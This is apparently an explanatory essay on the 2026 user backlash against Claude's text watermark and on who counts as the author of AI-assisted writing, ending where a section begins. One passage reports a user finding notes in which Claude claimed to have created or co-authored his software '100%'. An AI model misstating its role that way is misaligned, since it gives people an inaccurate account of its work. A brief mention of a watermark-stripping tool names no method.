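# User backlash against AI-content marks and the dispute over who wrote AI-assisted text

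## The watermark on Claude's text and how users reacted

In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, announced that text from its new models would carry an invisible watermark, a pattern in the choice of words that software with a secret key can detect. The European Union's AI Act had begun to require AI providers to mark the text their systems generate. Within days some paying customers wrote on social media that they had cancelled their subscriptions. Many argued that they had supplied the instructions, context and decisions, so the text was theirs and a mark would misrepresent it. Others welcomed the change, arguing that readers ought to know when a machine has worded what they are reading.

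The dispute mixes the factual question of whether an AI system helped produce a text with the question of who should be credited as its author.

### Kinds of mark

A provenance mark is a signal attached to content to show that an AI system took part in making it. The backlash was over one kind, the text watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the watermark is a pattern in low-stakes word choices, such as whether a cold day is "overcast" or "grey". Anthropic adds no hidden characters, and the pattern holds no information about the user or the conversation. Because the pattern is in the words themselves, copying and pasting the text preserves it.

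Unlike a watermark, a Content Credential is a signed note in a file's metadata, the data stored alongside the content, that records what made or processed the file. It follows an open standard that camera makers also use, called C2PA after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A credential can hold more detail than a watermark, but it is easier to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, file format changes and screenshots among the things that can remove it.

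A visible label is a notice, readable without software, that content was made or altered with AI. The social network X puts "Made with AI" on some posts. In the same week as the Claude dispute, that label appeared on White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt's resignation post and then disappeared, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the news site Business Insider.

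An attribution line is a written credit that names an AI tool. Programmers know it as the "Co-Authored-By" line in a commit, a saved set of changes to code. It also appears in journalism. The publisher of Abu-Fadel (2026), *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, lists an AI writer called "The Copilot" as author and Romy Abu-Fadel, a journalist, as editor.

People often confuse all these with the style detector, which attaches nothing to a text. Software such as Pangram estimates AI use from features of the prose, without a key or help from the company whose model produced it. Anthropic gives two examples of such features, frequent use of the construction "this isn't X, it's Y" and overuse of the word "quietly". Style detectors were already in wide use when the watermark arrived. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* noted on 12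 August that the newsletter platform Substack had built Pangram into its service.

Much of the dispute is about where to draw the line between AI-assisted text, which a person wrote with an AI's help, and AI-generated text, whose wording an AI produced.

### Three senses of "author"

Suppose a manager wants a memo proposing that the support desk move to a four-day week. The manager dictates an outline saying that the change should start in March, that the reason is staff turnover, and that customers will worry about Fridays but two people can cover Fridays in rotation. Claude turns this into six paragraphs. The manager reads them, corrects a date, signs the memo and sends it.

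The manager supplied the ideas and will get the complaints if the Friday cover fails, so the manager is the author if authorship means originating the ideas or answering for the text. Claude is the author if authorship means choosing the words, since it chose everything except one date.

Small changes to the story change the result. A manager who typed only "write a memo proposing a four-day week" would have left most of the reasons to Claude too, but would still be responsible for them. A manager who wrote all six paragraphs and asked Claude only to fix the commas would be the author in every sense.

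A text watermark depends only on word choice. Anthropic applies it to the words Claude picks, so a translation by Claude carries it even when all the ideas are someone else's. A human text that Claude has lightly proofread may contain too few words chosen by Claude for the watermark to be detected.

### The notice and the cancellations

Anthropic announced the watermark on Monday 10 August 2026 in a help-centre notice, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Claude models launched in the EU on or after 2 August would mark their text from the first day, "wherever Claude is offered, worldwide", and customers could not opt out. Anthropic builds the watermark into the model, so it applies to every product, including the chat app and the programming tool Claude Code, and to the versions of Claude that customers use through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

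Early reports focused on Anthropic's warning that Claude "may not be the original author" of marked text, because people also use it to proofread, translate and summarise. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*, noted on 11 August that marks could appear on edited human writing and that the detection tools were still unpublished. A day later, Axios warned communications teams that using Claude just to clean up a press release could leave an AI signature on it.

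Business Insider reported on 14 August that dozens of users had posted on X since that Monday saying they had dropped Claude, citing the watermark as a reason. Its reporters interviewed four customers who had cancelled, some of whom supplied confirmations. 凤凰网 describes the cases in some detail, and they vary more than the headlines suggest.

Vladislav Rajtmajer, a freelance developer in the Czech Republic, cancelled a Claude subscription on Tuesday and called the watermark the main reason. Rajtmajer used Claude for code review and translation, and feared that marked code could raise questions about whose work it was or trigger a penalty clause in a client's contract. Richard Echols, an AI consultant in the American state of Georgia who produced documents for businesses, cancelled on Wednesday, also mainly because of the watermark. Echols objected that it might appear on text that Claude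 had only revised. Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy, switched to rival tools the same day, worried that a spelling check or a corrected citation might leave a trace in workplaces and universities with strict rules on AI. Villarroya had been paying for Claude Max, a plan that starts at $100 a month.

Some users had concerns besides the watermark. Stevan Bogosavljević, a software engineer from Montenegro, had cancelled in July, before the notice, because of falling quality, limited access to Anthropic's best models and stronger alternatives, and the watermark only confirmed his decision. The watermark made Santiago Alessandro Rivera Martínez, who runs a digital agency, more worried about depending on a single supplier that can change the terms at any time. That worry would apply to almost any change a supplier imposed and has little to do with authorship.

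The posts on X are weaker evidence than the interviews, since anyone can claim to have cancelled. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* describes "supposed" paying users and names one, the maths and AI influencer John Ennis. He posted a screenshot of a cancellation and blamed a "ridiculous watermark idea". Some of those leaving also cited a Wall Street Journal article about the wife of Anthropic's chief executive, which was unrelated to watermarks. Some users admitted that they wanted to hide the AI's part in work that clients or teachers expected a person to have done.

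Watermarking also drew public support. Aadit Sheth, co-founder of an executive communications firm, wrote on X that audiences should be able to tell whether the words they read reflect a person's own thinking, and that watermarks are one way to do this. But a watermark shows only who chose the words, so the dictated memo would carry one even though the thinking in it was the manager's.

### How large the backlash was

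Dozens of posts and a handful of named customers are a small number for a company that had 300,000 business customers by September 2025. Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no rise in cancellations since the announcement. This is the company's own account and covers less than a week, so it doesn't show whether people left later. Still, nobody has produced figures showing a rise. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026), written for subscription businesses, found evidence of individual cancellations but none of "material churn". Gizmodo thought the episode might be "a blip".

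Complaints continued into September and were still hard to count. InternetUA's *Claude втрачає платних користувачів* (2026), a Ukrainian article of 18 September, names the watermark as one of the main causes of discontent among paying users, along with usage limits, curbs on outside software agents, a weak voice mode and the lack of image generation. It gives no numbers, and anyone who left that month could have had several of these reasons.

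AI companies had some warning of such a reaction. In a 2023 survey by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, nearly 30% of users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival did not (Willison, 2024). However, what people say they will do in a survey can differ greatly from what they do with a paid subscription, and the reports from August do not measure how many users acted.

### Anthropic's explanation

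On Friday 14 August, the day of the Business Insider report, Anthropic published its longer explanation, in which it said it had added the watermark to comply with the AI Act. In July the company had signed the EU's Code of Practice on marking AI-generated content, which had about 190 signatories, including several other large developers. The watermark's worldwide scope had particularly annoyed people outside Europe. Anthropic said it did not yet have "a durable way to scope it by region".

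The explanation also weakened the proofreading complaint somewhat. If a customer asks Claude to correct only grammar and punctuation, the watermark can sit only in those corrections, and Anthropic expects that they will often be too few to detect. This applies more to Villarroya's spelling check than to Echols's case. The pattern gets stronger the more Claude rewrites, and the detector cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. Anthropic also said that the watermark has no bearing on who owns a text or who its author is, and that it does not change users' rights under the company's terms.

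Several reports said the marking had already begun, and 凤凰网 gave 2 August as the start date. But Anthropic wrote on 14 August that "future" Claude models would have the watermark, and that it would add it to older ones over the following months. If that wording was exact, many of the people who cancelled over the watermark that week were using models that did not yet have it.

### From October to December

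Every's *Claude’s Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) points out that Google had watermarked text from its Gemini model since 2024, before Claude had a watermark. Anthropic's method is a version of Google's. OpenAI followed on 5 October 2026 with its own system, textGrain, and a more cautious plan.

OpenAI introduced its watermark first in the EU, where eligible users on every plan would start to receive watermarked text from ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, over the following weeks. Elsewhere nothing changed by default. Businesses using OpenAI's models through its API, the interface for other companies' software, could turn the watermark on for some models. OpenAI's American customers would therefore get watermarked text only if they asked for it, whereas Anthropic's had no choice. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early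 technologies with significant limitations".

OpenAI also restricted access to the detector to researchers and expert organisations that it approves case by case. One reason it gave was that a detector can miss a watermark or report one that is not there. According to *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* (Sharma, 2026), OpenAI also cautions that the system cannot determine how much a person contributed to a text, who created it or who owns it.

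Axios had reported that providers had until 2 December to bring their older models into compliance. On 3 December, Anthropic's help centre listed 19 models, all of which watermark text in the company's own products. Anthropic had still been filling gaps in the last weeks before the deadline. In the 10 November version of its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, four older models (Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5) had only one of the three kinds of support in the table, and Opus 3 was missing. On six of the older models, the watermark may still fail when a developer changes the settings that control how the model samples its words.

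The detector was still in what Anthropic calls private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, media organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply to use it, as can selected businesses that must check their own output under the Act. In August Anthropic had spoken of a free tool that would let users and third parties test a text, and it still plans to widen access. For now most people cannot check a text for the watermark, and Stellman (2026) complained about this in November in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. A university may thus be able to test a student's essay when the student cannot. Anyone can, however, use Anthropic's free checker to look for a Content Credential in a file.

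That imbalance explains why the companies' disclaimers did not calm everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI both deny that a watermark settles authorship, but teachers and clients decide whether to accept the work. Gizmodo quotes an angry X user who asked why a person outside the EU should have to watermark "my work generated by a paid subscription of Claude". The user claims the work as their own while acknowledging that Claude generated it. A client, editor or teacher who learns of the mark has to weigh that claim against Claude's role and decide what they can fairly conclude from the mark about the person who submitted the text.

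## The case that the person directing the AI is the author

During the August dispute a Reddit user put the claim to authorship into one sentence. According to Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency*, the user wrote of having given "the instructions, context, decisions, and countless refinements", while Claude was just "the tool". The comment doesn't explain why that work amounts to authorship, or why a watermark would then be wrong. With the missing steps filled in, the argument goes roughly like this:

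1. The user gave the instructions and the context, so what the text says comes from the user. This supports authorship in the sense of originating the ideas.
2. The user decided what to keep, what to cut and when to stop. This supports authorship in the sense of answering for the text, because a person who approves a text takes it on.
3. The user refined the draft many times, until the wording was right. Only this premise bears on who chose the words.
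4. Claude was a tool. It cannot answer for a text, so it cannot be the author in that sense. The premise leaves open who chose the words.
5. Whoever directs a tool is the author of what the tool makes. The comment leaves this unstated, and it is unclear which sense of "author" it needs.
6. A watermark tells people that the author was someone or something other than the user. This is unstated too, and it makes sense only if "author" means the chooser of the words.

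It follows that the mark misdescribes the text.

The premise that Claude is only a tool has serious defenders. An abstract posted by Foucault News (2026) calls "AI authorship" a category mistake, because a statistical system can't be held accountable or justify itself to anyone, and concludes that identifiable people must answer for what it produces. But that argument doesn't show that those people chose the words. In 1920 the Dadaist Tristan Tzara recommended making a poem by cutting up a newspaper article and drawing the words out of a bag. The poet doesn't choose the order of the words in such a poem, but that doesn't make the bag its author. So a text can have wording that nobody chose and still have a person who had the idea and signs it.

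The argument's weakest step is its claim about what a watermark shows people. Anthropic says the watermark has no bearing on authorship, so the claim is wrong about what the mark means. It may still be right about how clients and teachers will interpret the mark, which worried most of the customers Business Insider interviewed.

### Three complaints that people run together

Richard Echols, the consultant in Georgia, had written the underlying material, used Claude only for edits, and complained that "they add the watermark anyway", in the English wording given by Slashdot's *Anthropic Criticized For Adding Watermarks to Text that Claude Generates*. If that describes the work accurately, Echols is the author in all three senses. Echols was not claiming credit for directing Claude, so the claim to authorship depends only on how much Claude changed.

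Arturo Villarroya made a similar complaint, with spelling, citations, translations and light summaries in mind, according to 凤凰网. These jobs are very different, since a spelling check leaves nearly all the words alone and a translation replaces every one. The person who wrote the original still had the ideas, just as Tolstoy is still the author of *War and Peace* in English, but publishers usually print the translator's name as well. Monash Lens gives the sympathetic case of a researcher who asks Claude to put their own hard-won findings into fluent English, so that most of the wording is Claude's.

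Rands in Repose's *No way to opt out* (2026) treats books and software differently. Its author, who also wrote the management book *Managing Humans*, had used Claude for editing, research and data but had written every page of the books, and was furious that a mark might appear on them. The author had no objection to Anthropic watermarking software: "I am not claiming that I wrote any of that code." The author had presumably given Claude Code plenty of instructions and context, but did not think that this made the code their own writing.

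A Slashdot reader called kmleon had a stronger grievance. Kmleon had built some software with a custom AI tool and asked Claude only for some testing, then found about a dozen notes from the past year in which Claude claimed to have created parts of it "100%" or co-authored them. These were written credits, though, and a text watermark contains no such claim.

The Reddit comment complains instead that the user directed the text, even if Claude worded it. Brad Feld, a venture capitalist who has blogged since 2004, shows how much direction can involve. In *The Argument Against AI Writing Is At Least 2,400 Years Old* (2026), he describes a novel that had reached 34 chapters. He came up with the concept and worked with an AI called Phin Argofy on a "story bible", character arcs and detailed chapter sketches. Phin drafts each chapter, Feld rewrites it, and Phin uses the changes to improve its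 later drafts. Feld plainly has a claim to the ideas and, through the rewriting, to many of the words. Yet he says openly that he is writing the novel "with" Phin, so his readers would learn nothing new from a mark showing that an AI took part.

Still others argue that because they answer for the text, they should decide how to credit it. Feld quotes a version of this argument from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, who objects to publishing something unread under one's own name and holds that "a human being must mean what is said". This is a sensible rule for anyone who signs a text, but it does not establish authorship, because people often answer for words they did not write. A newspaper editor, for example, answers for mistakes in a column that someone else wrote. Answering for a text also does not always give someone the right to decide how to credit it. The manager who signed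 the four-day-week memo can probably decide that within the office, but a student cannot decide it for the university.

How much responsibility counts towards authorship also depends on the kind of writing. *Disaggregating Authorship* treats authorship as a cluster of separate things, including intention, accountability, origination, identity and labour, whose importance varies from one practice to another. In academic, legal and technical writing, a name mainly signals responsibility and oversight, while in expressive writing it also signals identity. On that view, someone who directs an AI and checks its output has a better claim to be the author of a business manual than of a love poem.

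### The developers' contracts

The two freelance and professional programmers interviewed by Business Insider had more practical concerns. Vladislav Rajtmajer was worried about the penalty clause. Stevan Bogosavljević disliked the idea of his code being credited to Claude. According to 凤凰网, he also did not want an invisible mark in code for clients, because it might raise questions about authorship, compliance or the client's policies.

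The authorship argument barely helps either of them. A client who has banned AI-written code wants to know whether an AI wrote it, and won't be satisfied that the developer gave excellent instructions. If the contract allows AI, the mark reveals nothing the developer needed to hide. The difficult cases are contracts that don't mention AI or are vague about it, since a client could then treat a mark as evidence of a breach that never happened. A developer can deal with this by asking the client before starting, but may lose some work as a result.

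### A camera, a director, an architect, a ghostwriter and a wall

People who defend AI-assisted writing often compare the AI to a more familiar tool or helper. AppleInsider's *Grammarly wisely killed off feature that plagiarized top writers’ voices* mocks a LinkedIn post whose comparisons run from spellcheck, Grammarly and Google to ghostwriting. These are very different kinds of help, since a spellchecker changes a few letters while a ghostwriter may write the whole book. AppleInsider's columnist retorted that people who post such arguments had done nothing but write the prompt.

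Among simple tools, the camera is the most favourable comparison for the person directing the AI. The photographer chooses where to stand, the lens, the exposure and the moment, and can see most of the picture before pressing the shutter. The camera then records whatever light comes in. Someone who prompts Claude can't see the text before it is generated, and the same prompt can produce different words the next time because the model picks many of its words at random. Prompting is more like the photographer's later task of choosing one frame from hundreds.

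Feld's history of writing tools has the same limitation. Writers adopted the typewriter and the word processor despite critics' complaints, but neither machine supplied the sentences. A Slashdot commenter compared AI to a wood lathe, which takes skill to use well. The commenter was arguing for disclosure and said woodworkers are happy to name the tools they used.

A film director is a better comparison for someone who works with an AI over a long session. Directors need not write the script, hold the camera or appear on screen, yet French critics in the 1950s argued that good directors were the authors of their films, and the idea has lasted. Directors are seen as authors because they work on the details. They watch a take, tell the actor to slow down, shoot it again, and later choose between the takes with an editor. A user who reads every draft and gives specific notes is doing something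 similar, while one who accepts the first answer is more like a studio executive who commissions a film.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *Distant Writing* (2025), calls a person who designs a story and has a language model write it a "meta-author", and compares them to an architect. He points out that the colonnade in St Peter's Square is still Bernini's, though Bernini neither made nor put up its 284 columns. But an architect's drawings fix the height and spacing of the columns and leave the builders little to design, while even a long prompt usually leaves most of the words open. Floridi's other example, Raphael, fits better in this respect, since he sometimes only sketched a painting and left his assistants to carry it out. But those assistants worked in his workshop and knew how he wanted things done, whereas Claude has only what the user has told it.

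Floridi also claims less for the meta-author than the Reddit user does. He cares about responsibility, "not ownership", and describes the human as the "co-producer" of a text, together with the model and the past writers whose work trained it.

Employing a ghostwriter is probably the closest match to ordinary use of Claude. The employer supplies a life story or a set of opinions, answers questions, objects to some passages and approves the result, while the ghostwriter chooses the words. In the Institute of Network Cultures' *Digital Tribulations 16* (2026), a writer who works with AI sounds like such an employer, saying that the previous six months' work would otherwise have meant paying a whole team of specialists. Readers accept ghostwriting in a politician's speech but would be annoyed to find it in a prize-winning novel. The comparison therefore shows that a person can respectably sign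 words that someone else chose, but not that the person chose them, because anyone who compares Claude to a ghostwriter has already accepted that Claude did the writing.

From the late 1960s, the American artist Sol LeWitt made wall drawings by writing instructions, often only a line or two long, for other people to carry out. One of them asks for straight lines connecting all the architectural points of a room. LeWitt accepted that two drafters would produce different drawings from the same plan, and the works are still his. His example supports calling the person who gives the instructions an author, but it is an imperfect precedent for prompting because the instruction is the main part of a LeWitt work. Museums show it beside the drawing, and visitors admire how much comes from so little. People who ask Claude for a report don't usually publish the prompt, and their clients would not pay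 for it. LeWitt also wrote of the drafters as collaborators, and museums often name them on the label, just as films list their crews, so his example gives the person directing an AI no reason to object when others learn who carried out the instructions.

### Patrons and their revisions

Floridi notes that Bernini's patron was Pope Alexander VII and Raphael's was Pope Julius II, and that a writer with an AI can be their own patron. This comparison suggests the strongest objection to the users' argument. Alexander VII wanted a colonnade, paid for it and could have rejected Bernini's design, but nobody thinks he was its architect. A person who tells Claude what to write may be in the pope's position rather than Bernini's.

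The US Copyright Office made this comparison in its March 2023 guidance, likening prompts to a client's instructions to a commissioned artist. *Prompting the E-Brushes* (2024) quotes the Office's reason, that users lack "ultimate creative control" over how a system interprets a prompt and what it generates. The comparison is a good one outside copyright law, whatever its place within it. Clients often give detailed instructions, supply background information and approve the final version. These are three of the contributions in the Reddit comment, and they don't make a client the author of a portrait.

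The usual reply is that a prompt is only the start. *Prompting the E-Brushes* argues that the Office misunderstood the technology and how people use it, and that users who make AI a substantial part of their creative process deserve recognition as authors. In *Agency and Epistemic Integrity in Distant Writing*, Rodrigues (2025) likewise describes the author as a designer or curator who guides the system through prompts and repeated refinement. Floridi divides the work into seven stages, only one of which is generating the text. The others include conceiving the story, setting its requirements, and checking, selecting and arranging the results. The person also has to decide when the text is finished, because the model will keep producing versions for as long as anyone asks.

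The science fiction writer Ted Chiang, a well-known sceptic, accepts part of this reply. In *Why A.I. Isn’t Going to Make Art* (The New Yorker, 2024), he argued that art comes from making a great many choices and that a short prompt contains very few. But he allowed that the film director Bennett Miller could be called an artist for his work with the image generator DALL-E 2. Miller wrote detailed prompts, had the program revise its images repeatedly, and generated more than 100,000 to arrive at the 20 in an exhibition. Boucher replied in *Yes, AI makes “Art”* that this sounded like "an awful lot of 'choices'" and that Chiang had refuted himself.

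I think Boucher is only half right, since Chiang's complaint was about the way most people use these programs.

Few people generate 5,000 versions of anything. For text, Chiang imagined a program that needed 100,000 words of prompts to produce a novel of the same length. Pixel Envy's *A.I. and Art* quotes him as saying that its user "could perhaps deserve to be called the author". He doubted that AI companies wanted to sell such a program, because their products attract users by giving them far more than they put in. In a later interview with TU Dresden, he called this "a dilution of intention". Chiang was talking about art, and a support-desk memo may not need as much intention in every word.

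Repeated revision doesn't fully answer the objection that the person is only a patron, because patrons ask for revisions too. A client who rejects twenty logos and likes the twenty-first has not designed a logo. The person's instructions between drafts matter more than the number of drafts. A client who says "make the bird face left and lose the circle" is doing some of the design, while one who says "try again" leaves the next attempt to the designer. In *Who Wrote This?*, the writer abelwrites describes taking some of an AI's suggestions, ignoring others and sometimes putting a deleted sentence back. That writer is choosing words, which is much more than a patron does.

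### One letter, written twice

Suppose two neighbours each want the council to reopen a footbridge. The first types into Claude, "Write a one-page letter asking the council to reopen the footbridge by the school." Claude produces 400 words about the detour, the children who walk to school and the need for a firm date. The neighbour signs and sends the letter.

The second neighbour starts with the same request and spends the afternoon on it. The neighbour tells the AI to state the length of the detour, 1.4 kilometres, and to put the children first. The neighbour cuts a paragraph about the bridge's history, restores it in round nine and cuts it again, then asks for three openings, picks the second and dictates a new last sentence. After twenty messages of about forty words each, the result looks much like the first letter. It is also 400 words long and covers the detour, the children and the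 need for a firm date.

Chiang roughly counts one choice for each word a person writes, a measure The Common Reader quotes in order to attack it. By that count the first neighbour made 14 choices and the second about 800, twice as many as there are words in the letter. The count is crude, since the single decision to put the children first reshaped the whole page, and some of the other messages may have changed almost nothing. But it reflects a real difference in effort, which writers seem to feel too. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) cites earlier work in which writing with AI reduced people's sense of ownership and longer prompts partly restored it.

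A better test is what would have happened if Claude had produced some other competent letter. The first neighbour would have signed it, while the second would have sent it back because by then they knew what they wanted the letter to say and in what order. This gives the second neighbour a strong claim to the ideas and a partial claim to the words, with full credit for the last sentence. The first neighbour can claim only the idea that the bridge should reopen. The second neighbour has to answer for the 1.4 kilometres if it turns out to be wrong, and the first is just as responsible for anything wrong in the letter they barely read.

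If the second neighbour had typed "make it better" twenty times, the work would have taken nearly as long, but their claim to authorship would have been hardly stronger than the first neighbour's.

Claude chose most of the words in both letters, so a detector might well find the watermark in both. The watermark could not show the council which neighbour had spent the afternoon on their letter, but the chat history could, if the second neighbour had kept it and the council checked it.

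## The case that readers should be told

Some people think the users who cancelled had no real grievance. Monash Lens quotes one such critic: "The only reason you wouldn't want [watermarks] is to lie to people." On this view, the number of instructions a user gave makes no difference. Since users who are proud of directing an AI can say so, those who dread being found out presumably want people to believe they didn't use one.

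The remark is too sweeping, but it fits some users. A few admitted in August that they wanted to hide the AI's part from clients or teachers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and defends the watermark, suspects that many more had this motive, often without fully realizing it. Yet Mowshowitz thinks the main cause of the anger was hostility to Anthropic, since Google had watermarked Gemini's text for two years without a similar uproar. A quick survey also suggested to Mowshowitz that most of the concern was about whether the watermark would make Claude's writing worse. People who worried about that could have been just as angry even if they had nothing to hide.

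### Claudefishing

Substack's chief executive, Chris Best (2026), made a more careful version of the case in *Against Claudefishing* on 21 July, three weeks before Anthropic's notice. "Claudefishing" plays on "catfishing", deceiving someone online with a false identity. Best uses it for a mismatch between what readers expect and what they get, especially when they unknowingly give their attention to "something with no human thought on the other end".

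Best says that not everything made with AI is slop, and Substack itself uses AI to write software and translate posts. Best imagines a reader who is happy to read a sharp analysis presented with heavy help from AI, but who wants to spend time only on replies that a person wrote. Best argues that "people should know what they're getting", because the reader can't act on that preference without knowing which replies a person wrote.

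For the moral side of the argument, Best quotes the essayist Freddie deBoer, who goes to human-made art to find other humans and calls fooling him about it "just a con". Even if the text is good, deBoer loses the attention he meant to give to a person.

People who direct Claude closely can answer part of this charge. The Reddit user supplied the context and the decisions, so readers of the text were giving their attention to a person's thinking, though they are still mistaken if they think the user wrote the sentences. Of the two neighbours who wanted the footbridge reopened, the one who typed a single line and signed the result comes close to Claudefishing the council. The other, who spent the afternoon on the letter, does not, although the council would still be wrong about who worded most of it.

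Racket News, which publishes on Substack, points out that the company's business has always relied on the appeal of the human voice and that AI text threatens its profits. This commercial interest is a reason to be wary of Best's enthusiasm for detection, but it also suggests that readers' preference for human writing is real, because Substack is staking money on their willingness to pay for it. One Racket News reader had unsubscribed from more than one formerly good writer because the AI-generated articles all sounded the same, though that complaint is as much about quality as deception.

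### What readers use the wording for

Readers often want to learn something about the writer that the ideas alone don't show. A teacher who sets an essay on the causes of the First World War already knows the causes and wants to find out whether the student can weigh them and build an argument. The student's sentences are the evidence for that. A student who directs Claude brilliantly has shown a skill, possibly a valuable one, but not the one the teacher was trying to test.

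Clients and officials make similar inferences. A client who reads a lucid report may conclude that the consultant understands the subject well enough to answer questions about it. A council that receives a full-page letter about a footbridge may conclude that somebody cared enough to write it. These inferences were never entirely safe, since parents help with homework and companies hire speechwriters. They are getting weaker because a page of clear prose that once took some effort or skill may now take one line of typing. CNN's Harmeet Kaur observes in *What does it mean to put a ‘watermark’ on AI text?* that many people write badly, while AI models now produce prose that is at least serviceable.

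Aadit Sheth wants audiences to know whether words reflect a person's own thinking. That is a demanding standard for executive communications, where people have long paid others to word their thoughts. It also seems to assume that the person who does the thinking also chooses the words, which was not the case with the manager's dictated memo.

Still, thinking and writing go together more often than the users' argument allows, because many people find out what they think by trying to write it down. The one-line prompt for the footbridge letter did not mention a firm reopening date. Claude added a demand for one, and the neighbour signed the letter. If a councillor rings to ask which date the neighbour has in mind, the neighbour may have no answer, having agreed with the demand without thinking about it.

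What readers believe about a text's origin can also change how they read it. Doctorow (2026), in *The Claude Delusion*, illustrates this with a sunset. Someone who believes in an almighty God sees colours that God chose for their effect, while an atheist sees no choice behind them. Readers who come across an odd word in a poem will wonder why the poet picked it, but they would be wasting their time if a random number had determined the word. AI has already caused disputes over literary prizes.

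### "Grey" and "overcast"

Anthropic gave the choice between "grey" and "overcast" as an example of a low-stakes one. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* took this as proof that the company does not understand writing. Its reporter argues that the two words are different and that a writer can have any number of reasons to prefer one. The reporter's own might include the intended audience, that day's mood, an inside joke or a word that a third-grade teacher used all the time. The article also quotes the journalism academic Jeff Jarvis, who accused Anthropic of declaring "words fungible, language random, choice meaningless".

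404 Media was also unconvinced by the evidence that watermarking does no harm. Google compared about 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked with the method on which Anthropic's is based and some not, and the rate of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01%. The reporter objects that people who want a quick answer from a chatbot are poor judges of prose. Google also asked people to compare pairs of texts side by side, and they had no clear preference. In one pair, the model wrote "respiratory failure" in one text and "cessation of breathing" in the other. A doctor might not accept the swap, because a patient in respiratory failure can still be breathing.

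This complaint mostly fails as an objection to the watermark. Claude already made such choices at random, and the watermark changes only the source of the random numbers, so no careful deliberation has been lost. The reporter partly concedes this, having started the article angry at the watermark and realised while writing it that the real objection was to AI-generated text altogether.

The criticism is much stronger as a claim about writing, and it is awkward for users who say they were the author and Claude merely carried out their instructions. If the choice between "grey" and "overcast" can carry a mood or a memory, a user who leaves that choice to Claude has left out something a writer would have put in, and a reader who senses a mood in the word is responding to something nobody meant.

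A user who complains that a watermark tampers with important wording cannot consistently claim that choosing the wording was just a matter of carrying out the user's ideas. If the wording matters that much, whoever or whatever chose it made a real contribution, and readers have some reason to want to know about it.

Anthropic's view that most of these choices are trivial is surely right for a memo about Friday cover, and users who accept it can avoid the problem. But Claude also decides which reason comes first and how firmly to state it, which matters even in a memo. Users can regain control of those choices only by reading closely and changing what they don't mean.

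### Honest reasons to refuse a mark

Plenty of people refuse a mark without hiding their use of AI, though the blunt commenter treats the two as the same thing. The Rands in Repose blogger was furious about the watermark but openly said which jobs Claude had done on the books. Another Substack writer, timmoon, intends to "openly celebrate the machine in the room" in *A Digital Scarlet Letter*. Timmoon fears that publishers and readers will treat the mark as a verdict, and that it will catch honest writers while the real offenders get away.

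Others object to the principle. Mowshowitz quotes Eleanor Berger, who was not worried about the watermark's effects but did not want a paid service to alter its output for purposes other than the customer's. Mowshowitz replies that every AI model results from thousands of decisions that were not made for any one customer's benefit. That is true, but it doesn't show that Berger's objection was dishonest. The developer Guillaume Meyer went further and released a tool that Meyer says can strip the watermark from Claude's text. According to CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, Meyer said the motive was dislike of how Claude does watermarking, not a wish to enable fraud. That may well be sincere, but the tool will work equally well for people who want to deceive.

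Writers, including those who don't use AI, also fear false accusations. One Racket News reader, a self-described "old-timer" who believes in correct spelling and punctuation, had been accused of pasting in AI text, though the writing was entirely the reader's own. Alice Lemee, a ghostwriter quoted by 404 Media, warned that a single false accusation can do almost irreversible damage to a writer's reputation. Both were talking about style detectors, and Mowshowitz expects a keyed watermark to make far fewer such mistakes. Someone can consistently want readers to know about AI use and distrust the tool meant to inform them. Tech Trenches points out that deBoer, whom Best quotes on the con, had published a harsh critique of Pangram two days before Best's post.

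A fairer test than the commenter's is whether the writer would tell a reader who asked. Timmoon and the Rands in Repose author pass easily. The test is too lenient for some cases, because a reader with no suspicions won't ask. Substack's new tools partly deal with this by letting writers tell readers in advance, in their own terms, through a "How I make this" statement.

### Etzioni's objection

In a GeekWire column of 13 August, Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and former head of the Allen Institute for AI, agreed with Best that Claudefishing is "a harm worth addressing" but called it "the one a watermark can't reach". He proposes to "judge the outcome, not the tool", because a mark shows that a model was involved, and both slop and careful work can carry it. If someone has Claude condense their own memo, the result is marked, while rubbish generated with an unmarked model is not.

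Best admits that Pangram has the same weakness, since it can't show whether "great human care" went into a text. A Substack commenter quoted in The Next Web's *Substack adds AI detection to fight ‘Claudefishing’* similarly says that the presence of AI doesn't prove that no human was involved. In *Watermarks are not the solution*, Earp and three colleagues (2026) argue that in academic publishing, even if detection were perfect, the presence of AI-influenced wording might correlate poorly with a person's intellectual contribution.

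These objections show that a watermark is a poor way to tell readers what Best wants them to know. Most readers can't check for one, as Stellman complained. But readers may still have a claim to the information, and a sentence from the writer could give them more of it than a watermark does.

Etzioni's rule works well when the reader wants only the outcome. If the instructions for bleeding a radiator are clear and the radiator heats up, it doesn't matter who wrote them. The rule fails when the reader is using the text to judge the person who submitted it. A teacher can learn almost nothing about a student from an essay the student didn't write, however good it is.

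Etzioni doesn't fully follow the slogan either. Etzioni writes in the column that people should disclose AI use "appropriately", and told readers that Claude had done extensive work on the column. Readers could then judge the outcome knowing how Etzioni had produced it, which is roughly what Best asks for.

### Where readers most need to know

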